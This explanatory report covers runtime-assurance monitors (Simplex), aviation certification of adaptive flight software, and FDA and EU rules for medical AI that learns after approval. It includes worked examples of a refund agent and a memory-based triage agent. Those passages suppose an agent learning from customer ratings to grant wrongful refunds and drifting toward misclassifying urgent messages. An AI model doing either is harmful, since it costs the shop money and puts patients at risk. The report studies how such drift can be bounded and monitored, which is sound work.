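Unlike a permission, which stays the same at all times, runtime assurance adjusts a controller's authority to the situation. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally proposed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while they run, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The architecture has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches control between them. Hauge and Stølen describe a version for adaptive controllers, called Trusted Backup, in which the adaptive controller has control only while the monitor detects no anomaly and the process is in a state where that controller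 cannot cause harm. In aviation, the industry standard ASTM F3269 covers the use of runtime assurance to bound complex functions.

Suppose a learning controller drives a vehicle toward a wall at speed v, and the backup can only brake, at a rate b. The monitor checks the distance D to the wall every T seconds, and the motor cannot accelerate the vehicle faster than a. The learning controller may stay in charge until the next check only if

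D > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the farthest the vehicle can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 10 meters per second, with T = 0.1 seconds, a = 3 and b = 5 meters per second squared, the limit is 11.6 meters. This calculation doesn't depend on how the learning controller works, so the guarantee would still hold even if the controller retrained itself every night. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise notes that Simplex constrains what the learning controller may do without trying to make that controller fully verifiable.

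But the guarantee depends on the braking rate, b. If a wet road halves b, the vehicle needs 22.2 meters to stop. A monitor that waits to brake until the wall is 11.6 meters away would let the vehicle hit it at about 7 meters per second. As *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains, safe switching depends on how well engineers know the states from which the backup can still recover.

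If engineers always assumed a wet road, the vehicle would be needlessly slow on dry days. Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023) argues that fixed safeguards are too inflexible for open environments. Its example is a small passenger vehicle that stops whenever pedestrians come too close. In a crowd it would never move again, so once stopped it needs a different safety concept that lets it edge into gaps while watching whether people are paying attention. Engineers then also have to analyze how the safeguard adapts. Fraunhofer proposes that people write the rules for this adaptation in advance and continue to decide how much risk is acceptable.

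Simplex is harder to apply to language-model agents. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt such methods to failures caused by faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. *ADMITBench* (2026) borrows Simplex's separation between an untrusted component and an independent check to evaluate language models that advise on industrial plants. The model proposes an action, and a separate evaluator decides whether the action is admissible and reports the first requirement it fails. This approach lacks the formal guarantees of Simplex, which come from knowing how the physical process behaves.

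For the refund agent, the backup could be a short program that pays for returns the warehouse has logged within thirty days and sends every other case to the supervisor. Payments are instantaneous, so the shop has no time to recover from a mistake as a vehicle does while braking, but it can create that time by holding each refund for a day. Stopping is also not always safe for the shop, as it is for the vehicle, because a customer whose goods arrived broken is owed a refund. The agent should therefore not make the final decision to refuse a refund, and customers need a way to reach a person.

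### When nobody can write down the boundary

Some of the agent's decisions, such as whether a vase arrived broken, have no clear limit that software can check. Restricting the update rule helps least here, because nobody knows which combinations of lessons lead to bad judgments about vases. Testing requires less knowledge, because experienced staff can judge 240 customers' photographs one by one without stating a general rule, and engineers can compare the agent's answers with theirs. But this works only where the staff agree and for the kinds of damage in the photographs.

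A limit on authority can work even when no one can tell which decisions are wrong. Suppose a shop receives five damage claims a day, averaging $40 each. If the payment software allows at most $400 a day on them, the shop can lose no more than $12,000 in a 30-day month, even if the agent learns to accept every claim. The agent must be unable to change the software, and management must resist raising the cap after every busy week, or the cap will drift upward as the greasing interval did at Alaska Airlines.

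A cap works for refunds because wrongful payments lose the shop only money, and it can afford the total of many small losses. A cap would not work for an agent that advises patients, because one wrong answer could be fatal. If nobody can write down the boundary there either, the remaining option is to give the agent no authority to act and leave each decision to a person, though that person's attention may also drift.

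## How civil aviation certifies software that learns

In civil aviation, engineers must specify what flight software should do before it can be used to carry passengers. A controller that keeps learning in flight fits this procedure poorly. As of 2018, regulators had not certified any adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace (Nguyen, *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, 2018). American and European regulators have since focused on software that learns before takeoff and then stays fixed.

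### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is the main standard for software aboard civil aircraft. RTCA, an American association of aviation organizations, published it in 2011, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to meet its safety rules. Companies may propose another way, but few know what else the FAA would accept. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) pointed out that, for this reason, people generally treated the previous edition, DO-178B, as a set of requirements.

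Developers who follow the standard first assign the software a level according to the harm its failure could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). They write requirements precise enough to test, trace the code back to those requirements, test whether the program meets them, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. The tests must run every statement at level C, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the tests never run some of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Throughout, the developers control the configuration so that the version on the aircraft is the one they tested.

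All this evidence is necessary because testing alone would take too long. Jacklin notes that certification often calls for failure rates below one in a billion. If that means one failure per billion flight hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for some 340,000 years to log those hours. Approval therefore depends on knowing in advance how the software will behave.

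### Where a changing controller breaks the chain

The controller with one adjustable gain shows what goes wrong. Its plant follows x′ = x + u + d, the disturbance d is 0.5, and the loop becomes unstable when the gain θ passes 16.2. Suppose engineers write two requirements. The deviation must be below 0.1 after 30 seconds, which requires a gain above 6. The gain must also always be able to double without making the loop unstable, which requires a gain of at most 8.1.

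An engineer who chooses a fixed gain of 8 can justify that number from the two requirements, test it, and record it as part of the approved version. Suppose instead that the program raises its own gain at the rate 10x². After 30 seconds, the gain is about 7.1 and the deviation about 0.08, so the controller passes a 30-second test of both requirements. The test also covers all the code, because the program runs the same few lines in every cycle. But the gain passes 8.1 after about 48 seconds, and the loop becomes unstable after nearly eight minutes.

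The code and its configuration record are the same at the end as at the start, much like the refund agent's frozen weights. But a number in the computer's memory has changed, and no requirement justifies its new value, which came from the disturbance.

The engineers in this example could at least state the requirements. Stating them is often the first difficulty with a real adaptive controller, because its purpose is to handle situations that nobody has listed. Nguyen points out that requirements under DO-178C have to be correct and complete. A complete set for an adaptive controller would have to cover turbulence, slow actuators, the pilot's reactions, and adaptation to bad data, including electrical glitches like those that lowered the gains on the X-15.

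Most airliners avoid the problem through gain scheduling. Engineers work out a set of gains for each of many combinations of speed, altitude and aircraft configuration, and the computer selects the set for the current conditions. At any one point the controller is fixed, so engineers can test it there. Regulators accept this limited kind of adaptation because people chose every gain beforehand.

Tests of a controller that learns its own parameters have to show that it reaches good values soon enough to be useful. Jacklin considered this the crux of any certification plan. One obstacle is that the right values may not be unique. Two sensors on a wing may measure the same acceleration, a. A network that adds half of each reading gives a, and so does one that multiplies the first reading by 3 and the second by −2 and adds the results. No test can distinguish these networks while the sensors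 agree. If the second sensor fails and reads zero, the first network gives half the true value and the second gives three times the true value.

### What the studies of the gap proposed

Jacklin, who worked at NASA, reviewed 25 kinds of evidence under DO-178B and judged six harder to provide for adaptive software. These were the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the certification plan and the records of the software's life cycle. Jacklin did not include configuration management or traceability. Omitting them makes sense if they apply only to the program, which stays the same, but then they don't cover the learned values.

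Some developers argued at the time that adaptive software could satisfy every guideline with existing methods. Jacklin replied that a company could write all the documents, but the standard gave no measure of whether they were good enough. The FAA and the engineers it authorizes to review designs would have to judge that without an earlier approval to compare with, which helped prevent a first approval.

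Jacklin doubted that Lyapunov analysis, which is used to prove stability mathematically, would ever provide enough assurance for certification, although the mathematics is sound. The proofs require a model of the aircraft that may no longer be accurate after damage. They show that the controller will eventually settle, but not how quickly. Few engineers outside the field understand them, so they may not persuade the officials who have to approve the controller. Nguyen adds that standard Lyapunov theory does not show how close a system is to instability, whereas engineers can read this from the gain margin for fixed controllers.

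Jacklin thought detailed simulation was the most likely alternative, since developers could already get certification credit for it. The number of cases is a serious problem. If each parameter can take five values, three parameters require 125 runs, but ten require nearly 10 million. NASA was therefore developing a tool called RASCLE, which finds the direction in which stability falls fastest and searches there for failures. Jacklin also suggested testing the learning algorithm on invented aircraft models whose correct parameters are known. As Nguyen says, simulations can find problems but cannot prove that there are none. Even a clever search would miss the drifting gain if every run lasted only 30 seconds.

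Jacklin saw two ways to handle what simulation leaves uncertain. Engineers could narrow what the adaptive controller has to do, which makes it less useful but easier to verify, or they could add software that monitors the controller's learning in flight. One NASA tool used Bayesian statistics to estimate how well a neural network's weights had converged. Ten years later, Nguyen listed essentially the same gaps and recommended designs with as few adaptive parameters as possible.

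Two studies by industry teams traced the difficulty to current certification's assumption that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behavior before it operates. One of them, *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), surveyed intelligent and adaptive algorithms for NASA and identified the certification problems of each approach. It covered flight control and also software that might make the high-level decisions of a human pilot, so it dealt with a wider set of requirements that are hard to write down.

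The FAA commissioned the other study, *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016). Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues concluded that adaptive systems differ so much that it was extremely difficult to say which parts of DO-178C apply to them in general. They could do so for a particular system, so they took one example and worked out how its adaptation affected each objective in the standard. They mainly proposed beginning with the whole system rather than the code, and they drew up additional system-level objectives that might be needed to verify an adaptive system adequately.

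This seems the better starting point. In the gain example, every line of code is correct, and an engineer can see the danger only by considering the code together with the disturbance and the slow actuators. Leveson made the same point about the English chemical reactor. But a system-level objective still has to state what the adaptive controller may and may not do, so engineers still have to write requirements, though at a more suitable level.

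Wilkinson and colleagues also recall how aviation adopted expert systems, an earlier kind of AI that applies rules written by specialists. In the 1990s, these systems advised people rather than serving as primary decision tools, and they have worked safely in that role. European regulators now plan to introduce machine learning in a similar order.

### The FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI

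The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, distinguishes learned AI, which stays the same in operation once its training is finished, from learning AI, which continues to change in operation. According to the FAA, the critical difference for safety is whether the algorithm is under the designer's direct control or adapts in its operating environment.

Much of the existing certification system can be used for learned AI. The FAA expects its current regulations for aircraft equipment to be adequate, because they require a system to do its job without unacceptable hazards and do not prescribe how it works. Companies agree on detailed criteria with the FAA for each project, preferably starting with functions where a failure would do little harm. The latest collision avoidance standards already use risk models developed through machine learning. A manufacturer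 may collect data in service and train a better version, but each new version needs its own safety assurance before release.

Freezing the software ensures that the version that flies is the one that was tested, but the FAA acknowledges that engineers still cannot trace a network's thousands of weights back to requirements. The existing software guidance is therefore inadequate even for learned AI, which is frozen after training, and the FAA is looking for new methods. It thought that methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

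The roadmap offers manufacturers no route to approval for learning AI, though it does not ban such systems permanently. The FAA says that nobody can qualify each version of a system that keeps learning, so the safety case must address the learning itself. Assurance would have to be part of the learning process or of the environment in which the system operates. New regulations might be necessary, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification, in which the system would have to requalify at intervals. The FAA called this work a lower priority and expected it to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years.

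Under this distinction, the refund agent would count as a learning system as soon as it began to write its own memory, even with frozen weights. A coding model like Cursor's Composer would count as learned AI with frequent updates, since its engineers train and release each version. But the FAA says that having to assure each update limits how often a manufacturer can release one, and a new version every five hours would be hard to fit within that limit. The two classes are less helpful for an agent that changes its behavior only within a conversation.

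### Europe's frozen models

In its March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits its guidance to models that learn offline and are "frozen" at approval. It excludes online learning, meaning learning in operation. The guidance covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with people under their full oversight (Level 2). EASA will at first accept models trained on labeled examples only at level C or below, and models trained on unlabeled data only at level D.

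EASA calls its new approach learning assurance. Since engineers cannot trace a model's weights to requirements, they must show that the training data were correct, complete and representative, and that the model performs well on new data from its intended operating conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes this need to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. The method works for a frozen model because its training data are fixed and can be inspected, but a controller that learns in flight collects some of its data after the inspection.

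EASA began turning the guidance into rules on November 10, 2025, with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that it describes as detailed specifications responding to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, including systems that learn from labeled or unlabeled data. Aviacionaldia's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) said that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

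The main result in 2026 has been further draft guidance. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules and symbols, and Level 3 systems, which may operate without a person present. The announcement does not mention online learning, and reinforcement learning does not require it, because a controller can learn in a simulator and then fly with fixed weights, as the X-62A's did. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 among its recent work but no second proposal. It also included configuration control and performance monitoring in the evidence it expects, and suggested that regulators ask how a company will detect declining performance or changes in the data after deployment.

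### The joint industry standard

Neither regulator wants to write all the technical detail itself. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards organizations, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been preparing a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. The standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, would supplement DO-178C.

According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard covers only non-adaptive models that learned offline from labeled examples, up to level C. The slides list preventing online learning as one of the ways the standard limits risk. Once deployed, a model is to count as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, so the scheme does not accommodate a controller that may become incorrect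 as it keeps learning.

The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. The committee plans a second issue that covers more techniques, but the only example it has named is reinforcement learning.

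| Document | Status | AI that learned before service | AI that learns in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Plan from July 2024 | Possible project by project, starting with low-risk functions | Deferred for more research |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance from March 2024 | Levels C and D at first, depending on the type of learning | Outside the scope |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft | Labeled examples only, up to level C | Excluded |

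### Whether the software should stay frozen

The strongest reason to freeze flight software is that most flights are uneventful. Jacklin warns that an adaptive controller that can rescue a damaged aircraft can also make a healthy one impossible to fly, and Nguyen states as a rule that "incorrect learning is worse than no learning at all."

Freezing the software also lets flight hours from a whole fleet count as evidence about the same controller. If 300 aircraft with identical software each fly 3,000 hours, they provide 900,000 hours of evidence a year. If each aircraft's controller learns separately, there are soon 300 different controllers, with at most 3,000 hours of evidence a year about each. They may develop different faults and need different repairs. Pilots also have to know how their automation behaves and fails, which is harder to teach if it behaves differently between aircraft.

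The case against freezing software is that the conditions it runs in still change, as they did with Ariane 5. When the change is gradual, such as new routes or equipment, the manufacturer can monitor the fleet, train a new version and have it approved. That process is too slow for an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing. Gain scheduling cannot help much either, because engineers would need a set of gains for every possible kind and degree of damage.

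This objection is stronger when such damage is rarer, because the adaptive controller then has to be safer on ordinary flights. Suppose that once in 100 million flight hours an aircraft suffers damage that an adaptive controller can handle but a fixed one cannot. An adaptive controller that is always active then saves aircraft on balance only if it destroys healthy ones less often than that. Showing this with 95% confidence by flying alone would take 300 million hours without such a loss, or more than 300 years for the fleet of 300.

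Keeping the adaptation switched off until the crew need it can reduce the danger to healthy aircraft. Jacklin suggested that regulators might then certify it at a less demanding level, as an aid to the pilot. The precedent was an autopilot in Cirrus light aircraft with a button that levels the wings, even from a bank of 75 degrees. But that autopilot does not learn, and an adaptive controller switched on by such a button would get little use in service. The crew would also have only seconds to decide whether the aircraft was damaged in a way that called for it.

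Another possibility is runtime assurance, which pairs a complex controller with a trusted backup. The FAA plans research on it for learned AI, and asks in its roadmap why the backup shouldn't be used all the time if it can guarantee safety. A reasonable answer is that the complex controller may perform better on an intact aircraft. But the backup's guarantee usually doesn't cover a damaged aircraft. Neither controller then has a safety proof, and the adaptive one may be the better choice because the fixed one is already failing.

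## How medical-device rules treat locked and adaptive algorithms

Aviation regulators offer no route to approval for software that learns in flight, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, allows limited changes to AI devices after authorization. A manufacturer can describe future changes in advance and, if the FDA agrees, make them later without a new application. In principle, the device may even make the changes itself.

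### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms comes from the FDA's April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. The paper's examples are look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process, for instance to suit the patients at one hospital or the preferences of one doctor.

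The FDA divides adaptation into two stages, learning and updating. In the first, the algorithm learns how to change its behavior, for example from new cases added to its training database. In the second, the new version goes into use, and the same input may then produce a different output. Only updating affects patients, so a device could learn every day and still behave like a locked one between updates.

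The existing rules were a poor fit for devices that keep learning. Manufacturers had to file a new submission for any software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the FDA expected this rule to cover many changes to AI software, such as retraining on new data. A device that retrained itself significantly every night could have needed 365 submissions a year. According to Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019), the FDA had authorized only locked algorithms at the time.

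In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. Under this section, a manufacturer does not need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorized. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts such a plan should contain, and the version reissued in August 2025 keeps them. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorized it.

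### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also specifies how often updates will happen and whether they are automatic, meaning software implements them by itself, or manual, meaning they include some human step such as a review or a decision.

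The manufacturer must also say whether a change is global (the same for every device on the market) or local (different for a particular hospital or patient). The description of a local change should explain which local conditions justify it.

The FDA is open to automatic updates but treats them with more caution. It suggests that manufacturers limit what these updates may change and discuss them with the agency before applying for authorization. The limits are similar to projection, which keeps an adaptive controller's gain within a permitted range.

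The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test cases away from the developers. It also names the reference standard, the best available way of establishing each patient's true condition.
- Retraining practices say which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift in the data.
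- Performance evaluation sets the measurements, the statistical tests and the results that a new version must achieve.
- Update procedures cover release, notices to users and monitoring afterward. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

The refund agent has no such reference standard, since star ratings do not measure eligibility.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually. It must also explain how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. Changes that pass separately can still do harm in combination, as some of the self-written rules tested by Tayebati and colleagues did.

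### A patient monitor goes through its plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan allows this if the false-alarm rate falls significantly and the software's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it catches, stays within an agreed margin of the original device's.

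The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points, so the manufacturer has to show that the new version catches more than 87% of episodes. The retrained version catches 895 of 1,000 episodes in the test data. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

0.895 − 1.645 √(0.895 × 0.105 / 1,000) ≈ 0.879

This is above 87%, so the new version passes. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer updates the labeling, tells users, records the change and releases it without another FDA review.

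If the manufacturer had tested only 200 episodes and the software had caught 179 of them, the sensitivity would again be 89.5%, but the lower limit would be about 86%, so the new version would fail. The plan has to state that the manufacturer will record such a failure and not release the change.

Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that only an "unresolvable failure" blocks a change. If an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, the manufacturer may test again. Retesting is sensible when a test computer has broken down, but a manufacturer that too readily attributes failures to unrelated causes can get a bad version through. A version with a 5% chance of passing one test has about a 19% chance of passing at least one of four independent tests.

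The plan compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original guards against slow drift, since each version could perform slightly worse than the previous one and still pass a comparison with it.

The original version can be replaced as the reference, but only after an FDA review. Many manufacturers use the 510(k) route, in which they show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device had a plan for later changes, they must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. Once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later submission, they can compare against that version instead.

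### What a plan does not cover

A change must keep the device within its intended use and, with few exceptions, within its indications, which state the patients and conditions it is for. The FDA's other examples show where the line falls:

| Device | Change under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms at similar sensitivity | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
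| Skin-lesion software | Use on more smartphones with adequate cameras | Use with a thermal camera, or by patients themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
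| Imaging system used with a drug | Faster detection of lesions | Use in a new patient population or with a different drug dose |

In the ventilator example, the plan listed the change, but the manufacturer could not use the reference standard it had promised and chose another. Even if the new standard was just as good, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the FDA authorized the method of checking the change as well as the change itself. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA may seize it.

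### How manufacturers have used the plans

According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the manufacturer of Fibresolve, a lung-disease product, updated its diagnostic model under a plan that the FDA had authorized with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The manufacturer also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients. Fibresolve was a locked device before the update, and the manufacturer again tested the new version on locked data before release.

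Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers call this a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. However, the final guidance came out only in December 2024, so many of these manufacturers had to plan their products without it.

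*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* suggests that use of these plans is growing. In FDA data up to April 2026, the review found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Most of the planned changes involved retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. The devices' public summaries did not mention continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain these details, since manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of public summaries, but doctors and outside researchers cannot check whether they do.

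None of this shows that any authorized device learns continuously in use. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive still described the AI devices on the market as locked. If the FDA has authorized a continuously learning device since then, it is a rare exception. So far, manufacturers have mainly used the plans to replace one locked version with another.

The law firm Ropes & Gray gives two reasons why manufacturers may hesitate to prepare a plan. A plan takes a lot of work before the device is on the market and may not make later changes any faster. The FDA also refers manufacturers to individual consultations on important questions, including automatic updates, so different companies may get different answers. Baumhardt objects that manufacturers cannot add a first plan through the Special 510(k), a simpler application for changes to a company's own device.

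In 2026, the FDA refused a petition for a 510(k) exemption covering software that helps doctors detect disease in images. The radiology researchers read the refusal as confirming that the agency prefers change control plans.

### Europe's rules on continued learning

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems, which include most AI medical devices that need an independent body's approval. The manufacturer must have such a system assessed again after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the manufacturer determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

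*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how much detail the manufacturer must give. A description such as "the model will retrain on new patient data" might be enough, or assessors might demand acceptance criteria like those in the FDA's plans. Companies will not know until assessors or courts decide, or the European Commission issues guidance.

Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients in each of two groups, and doctors test only the patients whom an AI system flags. The system flags 80% of the sick patients in the first group and 40% in the second. The hospital's records will then show the disease in 8% of the first group and 4% of the second. If the system retrains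 on those records, it will treat the second group as half as likely to be ill and may flag even fewer of its patients.

The system then learns from its own biased output, which reinforces the bias. The refund agent is in a similar loop when a customer gives five stars for a wrongful refund and the agent learns from that rating to grant another. The FDA's guidance covers bias in data at length, but Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act is legally binding and explicitly covers feedback loops. It sets no limit on how strong a loop may be and gives no method for measuring it.

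These duties do not apply yet. The AI Act's general application date was August 2, 2026, but its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices were due to apply on August 2, 2027. On July 24, 2026, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI in regulated products and December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education.

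The duties may also change before then. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that the amending law lets the European Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where device law gives equivalent protection. Device law does not yet provide for change control plans, so an update that the AI Act would permit may still require a new assessment as a change to a medical device. In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding such plans, but Freyer and colleagues expect the reform to pass only in 2027 or 2028, if at all.

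They also think the proposal does not go far enough. A plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when applying, but some AI systems are useful because they adapt in ways nobody foresaw. Their examples include diagnostic models that keep learning from new data and agents that search databases such as PubMed, where new papers appear all the time. Such an agent's advice could change overnight without any change to its weights or memory.

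### Is an agent with a memory locked?

Suppose a clinic uses a language-model agent to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. Its weights never change, but it stores lessons in memory based on how nurses handle the messages. In March, it marks a message about a tight chest after lunch as urgent. By June, it has stored forty lessons about indigestion and marks an identical message as routine.

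Under the FDA's 2019 definition, the agent is locked only if its memory counts as part of the input, and a manufacturer could argue that it does. The same question of how to describe the system arises for in-context learning.

The FDA's own examples of learning include adding new cases to a training database, which is a good reason to reject the argument that stored cases count as input. A nearest-neighbor classifier, one of the simplest learning programs, learns this way. It stores past cases and gives each new patient the diagnosis of the most similar one. Its code never changes, and everything it learns is in the stored cases. If those cases counted as input, the program would be locked however much it learned, and the definition of "locked" would lose its purpose. An agent that retrieves lessons from similar messages works in much the same way.

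The clinic's agent does not neatly fit the definition of an adaptive algorithm either, because that definition requires a defined learning process. Adding a case to a database is well defined. But when a language model writes a lesson in its own words, the manufacturer can define when it writes and what it reads, not what it will write.

### What a plan for such an agent would specify

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer would have to state |
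|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which kinds of lesson the agent may store, which decisions they may affect, and how often each clinic's memory changes |
| Data management | How clinicians will judge the urgency of test messages, and how those messages stay out of the memory |
| Retraining practices | Which feedback leads to a lesson, and which model writes it |
| Performance evaluation | The lowest acceptable sensitivity for urgent messages, compared with the agent with an empty memory and with the previous version |
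| Update procedures | How nurses learn of a change, and how to restore an earlier memory without the agent relearning the deleted lessons |
| Impact assessment | How lessons affect one another, and what the whole memory does |

The description of modifications is the hardest part to write because the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, and free-text lessons are neither limited nor specific. In Diemert and Weber's terms, a plan suits changes from a fixed list (Types I and II) but not changes that nobody listed in advance (Type III). The manufacturer could restrict the memory to a few kinds of entry, such as the clinic's abbreviations and the names of its departments. The agent would learn less, but the FDA could see which kinds of changes it was authorizing.

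Testing would limit how often the memory could change. These updates are local, because each clinic's agent learns from its own patients. Suppose the original agent catches 95% of urgent messages, and the plan allows a loss of less than 3 points. To have an 80% chance of passing a version that is exactly as good as the original, with a 5% chance of passing one that is 3 points worse, the manufacturer needs about

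n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03² ≈ 330

urgent messages. A clinic that receives 200 messages a day, of which one in twenty is urgent, takes about a month to collect that many. Even if clinicians judged every message promptly, the clinic could approve a new memory on fresh local data only about twelve times a year, while the agent might write hundreds of lessons in a week.

The manufacturer could update more often by reusing old test messages. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will avoid bias from this reuse, because developers who repeatedly see the results learn what scores well. Even if the messages were kept out of the agent's memory, software that tried many possible memories and kept whichever scored best would gradually select lessons that suited those 330 messages rather than the clinic's patients.

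The plan would also have to cover the device's underlying language model. If an outside supplier replaced the model without notice, the device would change in a way the plan did not describe, and the manufacturer could be in breach without having done anything. The manufacturer would therefore need either a contract that fixes the model's version or its own copy of the weights.
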